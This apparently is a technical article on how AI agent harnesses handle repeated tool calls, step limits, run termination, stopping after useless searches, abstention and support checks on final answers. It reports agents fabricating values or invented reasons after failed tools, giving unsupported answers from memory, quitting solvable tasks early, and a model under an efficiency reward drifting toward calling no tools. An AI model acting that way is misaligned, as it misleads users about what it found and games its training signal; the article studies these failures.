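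The method transferred better to web research. On 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2%, with no loss of accuracy. The version trained only on CodeGym pairs lowered it to 6.4%. The effect on loops was a poor guide to the effect on success. Qwen3-32B, also trained only on CodeGym, had a smaller reduction in loops on ALFWorld, from 64.9% to 54.5%, but its success rate rose from 33.6% to 42.5%.

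### Training with a price on every call

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) also trained models to avoid repeated calls, as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary ones. They first examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of general assistant questions. According to a judge model, 82.8% of the runs contained at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with another. Calls that added no information were the most common kind of waste, but repeats were more strongly associated with wrong answers.

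Their training uses reinforcement learning and estimates in advance how many calls each task needs. The cost of a run is

$$u = \frac{S + R}{B} + (1 - C)$$

where $S$ is the number of calls, $R$ is the number that repeat an earlier call, $B$ is the estimated number needed, and $C$ is the share of the required evidence that the agent found. A repeat therefore counts twice. If a task needs six calls and the agent finds all the evidence in six, the cost is 1. If two of the six calls are repeats, it rises to about 1.33. At the standard setting, the reward for a correct answer then falls from 1 to 0.84.

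Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort mode. On GAIA, five of the six combinations solved more questions with fewer calls than the original models. The sixth solved as many as the original with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions that need several facts, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls but also solved fewer questions. The reward penalizes all calls and missing evidence, so these results don't isolate the effect of the double penalty for repeats.

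The penalty for missing evidence exists because an agent can avoid every penalty for calling tools by not calling any. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training it moved towards calling no tools.

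## How does a run end, and what happens at the step limit?

A run ends either when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness stops it at a limit on steps, money or time. The model usually signals by calling a final-answer tool or by replying without a tool call. If the run reaches a limit first, the harness has to determine what to return to the user.

### Two ways to signal the end

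In smolagents, the model ends the run by calling a tool named `final_answer`. According to Hugging Face's documentation, each step returns either nothing, in which case the loop continues, or the final answer.

The Claude Agent SDK ends a run without such a tool, when the model replies only with text. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, an agent has to fix failing tests. Over three turns, it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. In the fourth, it replies that the tests pass, and the SDK returns that text as the result. OpenAI's Agents SDK ends runs in a similar way, but if the model hands the task to another agent, the SDK switches to that agent and continues the run.

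A final-answer tool makes it easy to get an answer of a fixed type. Its schema can require a number, a unit and a list of sources as separate fields, so the program that receives the answer doesn't have to find the number in a paragraph. The main weakness is that the model may never call the tool. It may write a good answer as ordinary text, which the harness has to reject, using up a step, or it may keep searching until it reaches the limit.

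Ending the run when the model replies without a tool call suits conversation, because the model can answer directly. Typed answers are still possible. For example, the Claude SDK can check the output against a required structure, though the run ends in an error if no attempt passes within the retry limit. But many replies without a tool call are not answers.

| The model's reply | Harness with a final-answer tool | Harness that ends on a reply without a call |
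|---|---|---|
| The finished answer, as text | Rejects it and asks for the tool | Ends correctly |
| A progress remark, such as "I'll check the results next" | Rejects it and continues | Ends too early |
| A question to the user | Rejects it, unless the agent has a tool for asking | Ends, even if no user is there to reply |
| Text cut off at the output limit | Rejects it and continues | Ends with half an answer, unless it checks for this |

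The Claude SDK returns a field that gives the reason the model stopped writing, which is enough to identify some of these cases. The field is `max_tokens` if the reply reached the output limit and `refusal` if the model declined the request. It would normally be `end_turn` for both a finished answer and a progress remark, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and harness, and found that some runs ended with a progress remark and others with a question. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max, working in Claude Code, stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and said it was ready for the next instruction, but had run no experiment and submitted no result. In another, the same model started a forecasting job in the background and asked the user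 what to focus on next. No user was there, so the harness killed the job and the run produced nothing.

A harness with a final-answer tool would have rejected both replies, although the model might still have called the tool too early. Here the harness could also have checked for the required results file before ending the run.

### Stopping too early and too late

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define two opposite errors. In premature termination, the agent stops before it has met the requirements for ending the task. In a termination miss, it has already given its final answer but keeps reasoning or calling tools. They express the errors as conditions on the record of a run:

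$$\text{premature} = \neg\,\text{goalMet}\bigl(\text{output}_{\text{last}},\ \text{endReq}(H)\bigr)$$

$$\text{missed} = \exists\, n_f \in N_{\text{output}} : |N_{\text{post}}| > 0 \,\wedge\, \text{continued}(n_f, N_{\text{post}})$$

$H$ is the whole transcript, and $\text{endReq}$ extracts the instructions' requirements for the final output. $N_{\text{output}}$ is the set of steps that give a final answer, $n_f$ is one such step, and $N_{\text{post}}$ is the set of the agent's steps after $n_f$. A language model judges whether the last output meets the requirements ($\text{goalMet}$) and whether the agent continued after answering ($\text{continued}$).

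The four-turn run counts as premature termination because the task required a result and the last output contained only a plan. Fei and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for giving up at the first sign of difficulty. That definition fits the run less well because the agent had not executed any code or met any difficulty.

The formal condition depends only on the last output. A run that the harness cut off at its limit would therefore also count as premature, even though the model didn't choose to stop. An answer with every required part would pass even if the agent had done too little research, so the condition doesn't test whether agents stop once they have enough evidence.

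If the harness has a final-answer tool, it ends the run when the model calls that tool. The run can still fail to end (a termination miss) if the model writes its answer as text beside another tool call, because the harness then runs that call and continues, whether or not it has a final-answer tool. A termination miss can also happen if the harness ends the run only on a reply without a tool call, but a setting forces the model to make a call in every reply.

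An agent can also lose a usable result if it keeps working without submitting it. In another of Fei and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.7-Max built a simulation whose result contradicted its hypothesis. It then decided its metric was flawed and wrote a second simulation, which was too slow. The run ended after about 1,599 seconds, while the agent was still simplifying the code. This doesn't count as a termination miss, because the agent never gave a final answer. If it had saved the first result as a provisional answer, the harness could have returned it.

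Early stopping seems to account for few of the failures in these tasks. Together with two other errors, over-tuning minor details and persisting with a failed approach, it made up about 3% of the 12,712 failures that a judge agent found in 800 runs. All the runs had fixed time and token limits, and Fei and colleagues can't rule out that this pressure made some agents stop early. The limits are unlikely to explain a run that lasted 65 seconds.

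Judge models do not yet reliably find such errors after a run. Bi and colleagues built a tool that checks for ten types of failure separately, and tested it on 303 runs with inserted failures. With GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 as the judge, the tool's findings included the right type in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% when the same models read the whole run at once. These figures combine all ten types, so they don't measure how well the tool detects termination errors.

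### Limits on steps, money and time

A step limit is the simplest way to stop a run that doesn't end by itself. The default is 20 steps in smolagents and 15 in LangChain's older agent class (*max_iterations*). The Claude SDK doesn't limit turns or spending by default. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that a prompt such as "improve this codebase" can lead to a long run, and it recommends setting a budget for agents in production.

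The same step limit can mean different things in different harnesses. The Claude SDK counts only turns with tool calls, however many calls each turn contains. A limit of two would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's example before it edited the file. If a user message is still waiting when a turn reaches the limit, the SDK starts a new turn for it and resets the count, so the limit doesn't cap the whole session.

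A step limit gives only loose control over cost, because later steps tend to cost more as the transcript grows. The Claude SDK's `max_budget_usd` setting caps spending directly, including the cost of any agents the main agent starts. Neither limit helps if a tool hangs, since the step never finishes and spending may not rise, so the harness also needs a time limit for each tool call and for the whole run.

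Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after 7 steps on HotpotQA and 5 on FEVER because they found that more steps did not improve its results. Of the runs with correct answers, only 0.84% used all 7 steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% used all 5 on FEVER.

Those limits suited one model with simple tools and short questions. In Lin and colleagues' tests on harder web research, accuracy with one call per step kept rising as the step limit was raised well beyond 10. A developer can repeat Yao and colleagues' check for a new task by running the agent with a generous limit and recording the step at which correct runs end.

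### What the harness returns at the limit

When a run reaches its limit, the harness has several options.

| Response | What the user gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report an error | No answer | Completed work may be lost |
| Return partial work | A summary and a list of what remains | Someone still has to finish the task |
| Force an answer from the transcript | An answer that looks normal | The transcript may not contain the answer |
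| Switch to another method | An answer from a different source | The answer may ignore what the agent found |
| Resume with a higher limit | A later answer, if the agent finishes | A stuck agent spends more for nothing |

When a run reaches its turn or budget limit, the Claude SDK reports an error, such as `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd`, and leaves out the answer field. The report still includes the cost, the number of turns and a session ID. A developer can use that ID to resume the run with its earlier context and a higher limit.

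OpenAI also treats reaching the turn limit as a failure, and its SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error. By contrast, a run that pauses for human approval should resume from the same state. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes being unable to retrieve the final output or even the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. Catching the error and trying one more round of tool calls raised it again. A harness can avoid losing tool results by saving each observation outside the run as it arrives.

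Smolagents has a function, `provide_final_answer`, that asks the model to answer the task from the logs of the run. In a Rust version of the library, the code on Docs.rs calls this function when the agent reaches the step limit without an answer. The code returns the forced answer as ordinary text, just like an answer the agent chose to submit. If there is still no answer, it returns "Max steps reached without final answer" in the same way, so a program could mistake the failure message for an answer.

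Forcing an answer at the step limit can be worthwhile. In Lin and colleagues' tests, which allowed 10 steps with one call per step, runs averaged 9.7 steps, so most answers were probably forced. The agent was still right on 44% of tasks, compared with 8% without tools.

But the user needs to know that the harness forced the answer. Suppose the harness had stopped the search for the architect of the railway station in Ilse Marend's birthplace after three steps. The only architect in the transcript would have been Jonas Tveld, who designed the railway museum, so a forced answer would probably have named him. The harness could return it like this:

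```
{"answer": "Jonas Tveld", "ended_by": "step_limit",
 "forced": true, "steps": 3}
```

With this label, the user can discard the answer, resume the run or ask a person to check it. Researchers measuring accuracy also need the label to tell whether a wrong answer came from a model that stopped too early or from a limit that was too low.

The harness should add the label itself, because it can detect how the run ended. The alternative is to ask the model to add it. GitCode's *CRITICAL*, a prompt for an agent that has run out of steps, tells the model to stop using tools, state that it has reached the limit, summarize its work and list what remains. The summary is useful to anyone continuing the task, but the model may not follow any of these instructions. A harness can enforce the ban on tools by refusing every further call.

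Yao and colleagues instead switched to sampled chain-of-thought when a run reached the limit without an answer, which raised ReAct's HotpotQA score by 7.7 points. Because the switch affected only those runs, at least 7.7% of the HotpotQA runs must have reached the limit. The true share was probably much higher, since sampled chain-of-thought alone was right on only a third of the questions.

A fallback answer also needs a label. The model produces it from what it learned in training, without using the transcript, so the answer is unsupported even when it is correct.

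### Loops that no limit covers

A limit works only if it applies to every path that can repeat. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the programs of published agents for paths that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. They call such a path an infinite agentic loop. The calls don't have to be identical, and the fault is in the harness.

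Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses the code without running it:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits, because frameworks express the same behaviour in different ways.
2. It joins these parts into a graph and looks for cycles, including those that a framework creates without a visible loop in the code.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can reach and that use costly operations or make the stored data grow.
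4. It discards any cycle that a limit covers. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output.
5. It uses GPT-5.5 to remove likely false alarms.

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python projects built with eight agent frameworks. It found 340 possible loops and reported 74 after the last stage. The researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six had limits that the tool did not detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

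The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. Precision is the share of the tool's reports that were right, so it doesn't account for loops the tool missed. When the researchers reviewed extra alerts from two other detection methods on 264 of the projects, they found seven more loops. A confirmed loop is one that could run without a limit, but the researchers did not observe these agents running forever.

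| Pattern | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error, with no limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls, with no limit | 16 |
| Agents messaging one another, with no turn limit | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage, with no effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Agents that run, delegate to or evaluate one another | 5 |

All 68 loops lacked a strong limit. In 28, a tool's result controlled whether the program tried again, and in 26, the model's output controlled whether the program stopped. Some loops had both causes.

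In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the harness adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the transcript and calls the model again whenever a reply contains neither a tool call nor usable text. Nothing limits the number of attempts, so a model that kept sending empty replies would keep the loop running and the transcript growing.

Where a limit is placed matters as much as its value. In the Bisheng project, the function that calls the model has its own loop, which continues as long as the model keeps requesting web searches. A step limit in the agent's main loop wouldn't stop it, because the function doesn't return until the inner loop ends. The opposite mistake is to limit an inner agent's turns while an outer loop keeps restarting it.

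A harness with a final-answer tool can have the same fault. If it retries every reply that lacks a call and doesn't count the retries as steps, a model that never calls the tool can keep the run going indefinitely. Counting each rejected reply as a step prevents this.

Hou and colleagues advise developers to limit the number of steps in every run, the number of retries and the time spent on them, and the size of the transcript. They also recommend that frameworks apply default limits to the whole repeated path and warn developers about any loop those limits don't cover.

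## Do agents stop searching when their results are useless?

A step limit ends every run, but an agent whose search tool has stopped working should give up sooner. Rules against repeated calls don't make it stop, because it can word every search differently and still find nothing. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop searching once they have judged their results useless. Most recognized that the results were useless but kept searching.

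One useless result is only weak evidence that a source has failed. A better query may work, or the source may recover, so an agent that leaves at once loses whatever the source would have returned later. But if it never leaves, it wastes its whole budget on a source that has failed. An agent should therefore become more likely to stop with each consecutive useless result, and restart the count after a useful one.

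### A search tool that fails on a schedule

The agents answered HotpotQA questions in the ReAct format, using the actions `search`, `lookup` and `finish`. They could take up to eight actions per question, including `finish`. Each question came with its own ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The researchers made the source fail by replacing an observation with a paragraph from another question's set, so they knew at every step whether a result could help.

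The source followed one of six schedules: it worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or failed from the third result onwards. Overall success is the average over all six, so neither always giving up nor never giving up is a good policy.

The basic prompt left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. An agent without this information may have good reason to keep searching, so other versions of the prompt included it.

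### Judgments, beliefs and actions

An agent may keep searching because it misjudges the results, because it expects further searches to pay off, or because it doesn't act on what it has concluded. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues recorded three things after each result:

- **The judgment.** They copied the conversation and asked the model whether the last observation was useful, with a one-word reply.
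- **The belief.** On another copy, they asked for the model's chance of success if it continued and if it answered now.
- **The action.** This is what the agent actually did next.

The agent never saw the questions or its replies on the copies, so they could not affect the run. For most runs, the researchers collected the judgments afterwards by replaying the record.

### Stopping by evidence, clock or deadline

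You can't tell from a success rate why an agent stopped. Suppose three agents each face ten questions with a source that always fails, and all three can answer the same four from memory.

| Agent's policy | Correct answers | Answers on, with 8 actions | Answers on, with 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: answer after five useless results in a row | 4 of 10 | Action 6 | Action 6 |
| Clock: always answer on action 6 | 4 of 10 | Action 6 | Action 6 |
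| Deadline: answer on the last action | 4 of 10 | Action 8 | Action 16 |

The deadline, clock and evidence agents all have the same success rate. Doubling the budget distinguishes the deadline agent from the other two, but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Comparing what they do at action 6 after two different histories does. In one history, all five results were useless. In the other, the second result was useful and the last three were useless. The evidence agent answers in the first case and continues in the second, while the clock agent answers in both.

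The time-matched contrast, $\Delta$, applies this comparison to real runs. Let $u_t$ be the number of consecutive useless judgments after $t$ results. Then

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t\Bigl[P(\text{answer} \mid u_t = t) - P(\text{answer} \mid 1 \le u_t \le t-2)\Bigr]$$

The first probability covers histories in which every result was useless. The second covers those in which the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger for steps with many histories of both kinds. The last action is left out because it is the agent's final chance to answer.

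$\Delta$ is positive if stopping depends on the run of useless results and zero if it depends on the clock or the deadline. It is negative if the agent answers more readily once it has found something useful. A negative value can be reasonable, but it means the agent isn't stopping because useless results have built up.

More failures also mean a later step, so a simpler measure that compared how often agents answer after four or five failures with how often they answer after one or two would mix the two effects. A simulated agent that always answered on action 6 scored +0.50 on that measure and zero on $\Delta$. Another that answered after five useless judgments in a row scored +0.38 on $\Delta$, which is a reference point for the real agents.

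### What the agents did without help

The experiment covered seven agents and recorded the judgments of six. These six labeled a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them could also recognize useful results. Four labeled a necessary paragraph useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. But Search-R1, a model trained to search, also labeled 89% of real results useless.

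The table covers questions on which the source failed throughout and the model judged five results in a row useless.

| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions it then answered unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of such questions. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284, or 40%. (Its judgments came from these forced runs, on the same questions.)

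The models' estimates of the value of continuing or answering don't explain why they kept searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering now. When its own estimates favoured answering at once, Llama-3.1-8B did so only about 5% of the time (32 of 595 occasions), and Qwen2.5-7B about 11% (267 of 2,443).

Stopping would usually have scored better in the experiment. For the three smallest models, answering right after the fifth result was judged useless succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing to search succeeded at most 7% of the time. However, none of the sources in this comparison recovered after five failures.

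Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead argue, in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, that models judge search results less objectively after issuing the search themselves. They used 245 searches that had returned clearly irrelevant results, so the right move was to search again. Most models did about 15% to 30% better when the prompt presented the results as outside information rather than the outcome of their own search. But the test recorded each model's next action rather than its judgment of the results, so a model could have recognized the results as irrelevant and opened a page anyway.

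In the HotpotQA experiment, the models could see their own searches when they judged the results, and they were still nearly always right. But those results were unrelated paragraphs, which are easy to dismiss. When the failed results were on topic, the four open models in the main tests called them useless 84% to 97% of the time. After judging results useless five times, they gave an answer on 2% to 23% of questions. Distorted judgment may therefore add to the problem in real searches, but agents also fail to act on correct judgments.

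### Six ways to make an agent stop

Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompt or the harness in six ways.

- **Permission.** The prompt allows the agent to answer from its own knowledge if the results don't help.
- **Budget.** The prompt adds the limit of eight actions and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong. The harness shows how many actions remain.
- **Stated rule.** Along with permission, the prompt tells the agent to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row.
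- **Price per call.** On top of the budget, the prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 0.05 for each search or lookup.
- **Visible count.** The harness shows the agent its latest judgment and the running count of useless results. It then asks the agent to weigh continuing against answering.
- **Enforced rule.** After five useless judgments in a row, the harness allows only `finish`.

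The table gives success in percent, averaged over the six schedules, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 19.2 (−0.11) | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
| Permission | 21.3 (−0.16) | 26.9 (−0.19) | 42.3 (−0.32) | 51.7 (+0.01) |
| Budget | 32.8 (−0.18) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
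| Stated rule | 20.6 (−0.31) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (+0.08) |
| Price per call | 32.6 (−0.18) | 31.7 (−0.17) | 45.8 (−0.19) | 57.5 (+0.09) |
| Visible count | 36.0 (−0.24) | 26.6 (−0.14) | 42.6 (−0.15) | not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7 (+0.33) | 32.8 (+0.37) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 57.2 (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5 (+0.21) | 33.7 (+0.27) | 47.8 (+0.20) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

Qwen3-8B stopped too soon when it was allowed to stop. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the stated rule, but the other two models answered early regardless of what they had judged. Every open model did better when the rule was enforced than when it was only stated.

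Losing count doesn't seem to be the problem either, because showing agents the count did not make them use it to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded much more often with the visible count than under the enforced rule, but it was stopping early regardless of the evidence.

Only the enforced rule gave every model a clearly positive $\Delta$, which is true by construction because the harness does the stopping. The gains in success are more informative. Success rose by 2.6 to 6.4 points for the four open models, and from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On 300 fresh questions, the open models again gained 3.0 to 6.1 points.

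Part of this gain comes from submitting any answer at all. A control version of the rule labeled results "useless" at random, but as often as the model did. It raised success by up to 3.5 points for the three smallest models, and using the model's real judgments added another 1.1 to 2.9 points. Checking for words shared by the question and the result worked about as well as the model's judgments, so a harness may not need to ask the model.

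Asking adds three to five short model calls per question. The harness can avoid these calls by searching the agent's thoughts for phrases that dismiss the last result. With this method, the success rate stayed within about a point of the enforced rule's for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgment.

The threshold of five suits sources that recover after at most three failures. When the source recovered after five failures, the enforced rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%, because it made the models answer just before the source recovered.

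### What doubling the budget revealed

On success alone, stating the budget looks as good as enforcing the rule. Stating it worked much better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault is answering too early, and about equally well for the other three open models. The difference between the two methods appeared when the budget grew from 8 actions to 16. The source failed throughout these tests, and the median covers only the questions that the agent answered.

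| Model and condition | Median action on which it answered | Tool calls per question | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, budget | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0 → 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, budget | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7 → 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, budget | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, budget | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0 → 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, enforced rule | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 10.0 → 9.3 |
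| Llama-3.1-8B, enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 | 15.3 → 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, enforced rule | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 26.7 → 29.0 |

With a stated budget, the three smaller models kept searching until they reached the limit, whatever it was. They made about twice as many calls and gained nothing. Continuing to search does no harm if calls are free and the limit is close, but a developer who raises the limit to help with hard questions will also pay for more useless searches on broken sources.

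Qwen3-32B behaved differently. When told its budget, it usually answered around the sixth action. At that step it was equally likely to answer whether or not an earlier result had been useful, so it stopped mostly because of how many steps it had taken, not because its results were useless.

### Partial exceptions

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, stopped partly because of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran it on only 100 questions and did not save most of its judgments. Instead of calculating $\Delta$, they compared how often it answered at the same step when a source had failed from the start and when it had failed from the third result. The model was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had failed from the start, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

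Without the enforced rule, the agent answered 69 of the 100 questions when the source failed throughout. The rule took effect on 65 questions, including 29 where the agent had used up its whole budget without it. Enforcement raised the success rate on the failing source from 40% to 51%. Averaged over all six schedules, the success rate rose from 63.2% to 65.3%, which could be chance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 66.3% of 200 questions when the prompt stated a price per call, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule. With the price, it answered nearly every question, whether or not the results were useful. The comparison slightly favours the price because the researchers had fixed some formatting failures before testing it.

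Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning also led to early answers. When the source failed throughout, the model answered 97% of questions, compared with 11% without reasoning. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before getting any real result. Its average success over four schedules still rose from 46.4% to 54.0%, so guessing early helped overall.

### What an answer from memory is worth

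These success rates count correct answers from memory as full successes. When a source fails throughout, the transcript contains no evidence for any answer, so none of Claude Haiku 4.5's 114 correct answers was supported. A user who needs sources couldn't use these answers or distinguish them from the 170 forced attempts that failed.

The scoring also does not penalize guessing, because a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost $c$ points, the forced attempts would earn at most $114 - 170c$ points in total, which is negative once $c$ exceeds about 0.67. For the smaller models, which were right 15% to 17% of the time, the break-even penalty is about 0.2.

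Guessing had an even larger effect on FEVER, which the researchers reduced to two verdicts, so a random guess was right half the time. With a source that always failed, the enforced rule raised Llama-3.1-8B's success from 0.7% to 61.0%, mostly because the model answered more often.

Memory helps much less with obscure questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ReAct agents on 830 hard research questions with a fixed set of documents. On 366 of the questions, some agents retrieved a document that was sufficient for the answer and others did not. Those that found one were right 73.8% of the time and the others only 2.2%, so forcing an answer from memory would gain almost nothing on such questions.

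Stopping earlier could still save money there. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the searches added no new evidence, even counting any pages opened afterwards. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. An agent without the answer has reason to continue, so Liu and colleagues don't regard all of this as a failure to stop. They suggest better queries for an agent that has found nothing and a stopping rule for one that already has the evidence.

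When a search fails, switching to another source may be better than answering from memory. In a further HotpotQA test, the agents had a slower backup search that always worked, and the prompt recommended it when the main search didn't help. The main search failed throughout, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, and it answered 5.0% of questions correctly. When the harness disabled the failing tool after five results had been judged useless, that figure rose to 22.3%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The researchers scored whether answers were correct, not whether evidence supported them, but the backup search at least let these agents find evidence.

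### Getting an agent to say it doesn't know

If no source works and the answer needs support, the agent should abstain, which means reporting that it can't answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested whether agents do this by removing the passages that held the answers from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In one version, an ordinary search tool still returned its best matches, which were all irrelevant. In another, the tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable. The prompt let the agent answer "unknown" in every version.

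The table shows how often agents abstained on the unanswerable questions, in percent, averaged over two sets with 557 questions in total.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Instruction in the system prompt | Tool reports that it found nothing | Tool also suggests a new query or "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
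| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | not run | 1 | 5 |

The message worked very well for the two Qwen3 models and fairly well for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all three models, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. A softer warning, placed above the usual irrelevant passages, had almost no effect.

The two strongest models nearly always answered from memory. With the ordinary tool, they were right on about 37% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on about 46%. They responded more to the system prompt, which told them to answer "unknown" rather than guess, but still abstained on only about a sixth of the questions.

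Excessive searching also depends on the setting. Qwen3-8B usually used up its budget when Zhang and colleagues gave it unrelated paragraphs. Here, with the ordinary tool, it made only 1.2 to 1.4 searches on average and then usually gave a wrong answer. Irrelevant passages that match the query may look like evidence. With the ordinary tool, 65% of all the agents' wrong answers copied words from such a passage.

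Having a search tool can itself make a model less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models abstained on 54.7% of unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it. But search raised their accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Three kinds of prompting raised abstention by an average of 11.5 points among six of the models and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

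The figures for a tool that reports failure are a best case, because Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions were unanswerable and triggered the failure message every time. A deployed tool would have to detect its own failures. A detector based on search scores triggered the message on only 16% and 37% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, and Qwen3-8B then abstained on about 26%. A strict judge model flagged 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results on more than a quarter of the answerable questions, where an agent that follows the message usually loses an answer it could have found.

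## How can a harness refuse an unsupported final answer?

When the model calls the final-answer tool, the harness can withhold the answer at point D and have the model continue the loop. The harness can check the transcript to see whether the tool results support the answer, though it usually has no independent way to tell whether the answer is true.

### True answers and supported answers

A support check compares an answer with the transcript, so it can refuse a true answer and accept a false one. Suppose the agent looking for the architect of the railway station in Ilse Marend's birthplace reads only Marend's own page and correctly guesses Oda Brekhus. The check would refuse this answer because nothing in the transcript mentions Brekhus. If the town's page credits the station to the wrong person and the agent copies that name, the check would accept the false answer because the transcript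 supports it.

An action can also be correct but unsupported. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, describe an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. It first needs to establish that C2 is a duplicate, is still eligible for a refund and has the right amount. If it looks up a different charge, C1, and then refunds C2, the refund may succeed and even be correct, but the agent had no evidence about C2. They count an action as supported only if the agent had already established every fact that the action requires. By the same rule, a final answer is supported only if the agent had already established every claim in it.

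### How unsupported answers arise

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, gave agents 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools that they had to find through a search function. Every task had a solution, and the prompt told the agents so. The researchers sorted the failed runs of four models into three endings. A run ends in surrender when the model states that it can't determine the answer. It ends in a wrong tool value when the model gives an incorrect answer that no relevant tool output supports. It ends in search exhaustion when the model keeps searching and the run ends without a supported answer.

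The table gives each model's most common ending as a percentage of its failures.

| Model | Most common ending | Ordinary tools | Some tools blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Surrender | 77.3 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Wrong tool value | 58.8 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Wrong tool value | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Search exhaustion | 90.8 | 85.1 |

A check on the final answer would therefore catch many of DeepSeek's and Llama's failures but few of GPT-5.4's, which mostly came from giving up on tasks it could have solved.

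Some wrong values start with a tool that fails silently. When a broken tool in *PlanBench-XL* returned an error message, agents never passed the message to a later call as if it were data. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they reused the value in 42.2% of cases. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in final answers in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, but every tool result was unusable. If the result carried an error status, the model always reported the failure honestly. If the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of replies gave a value or invented a reason for withholding it.

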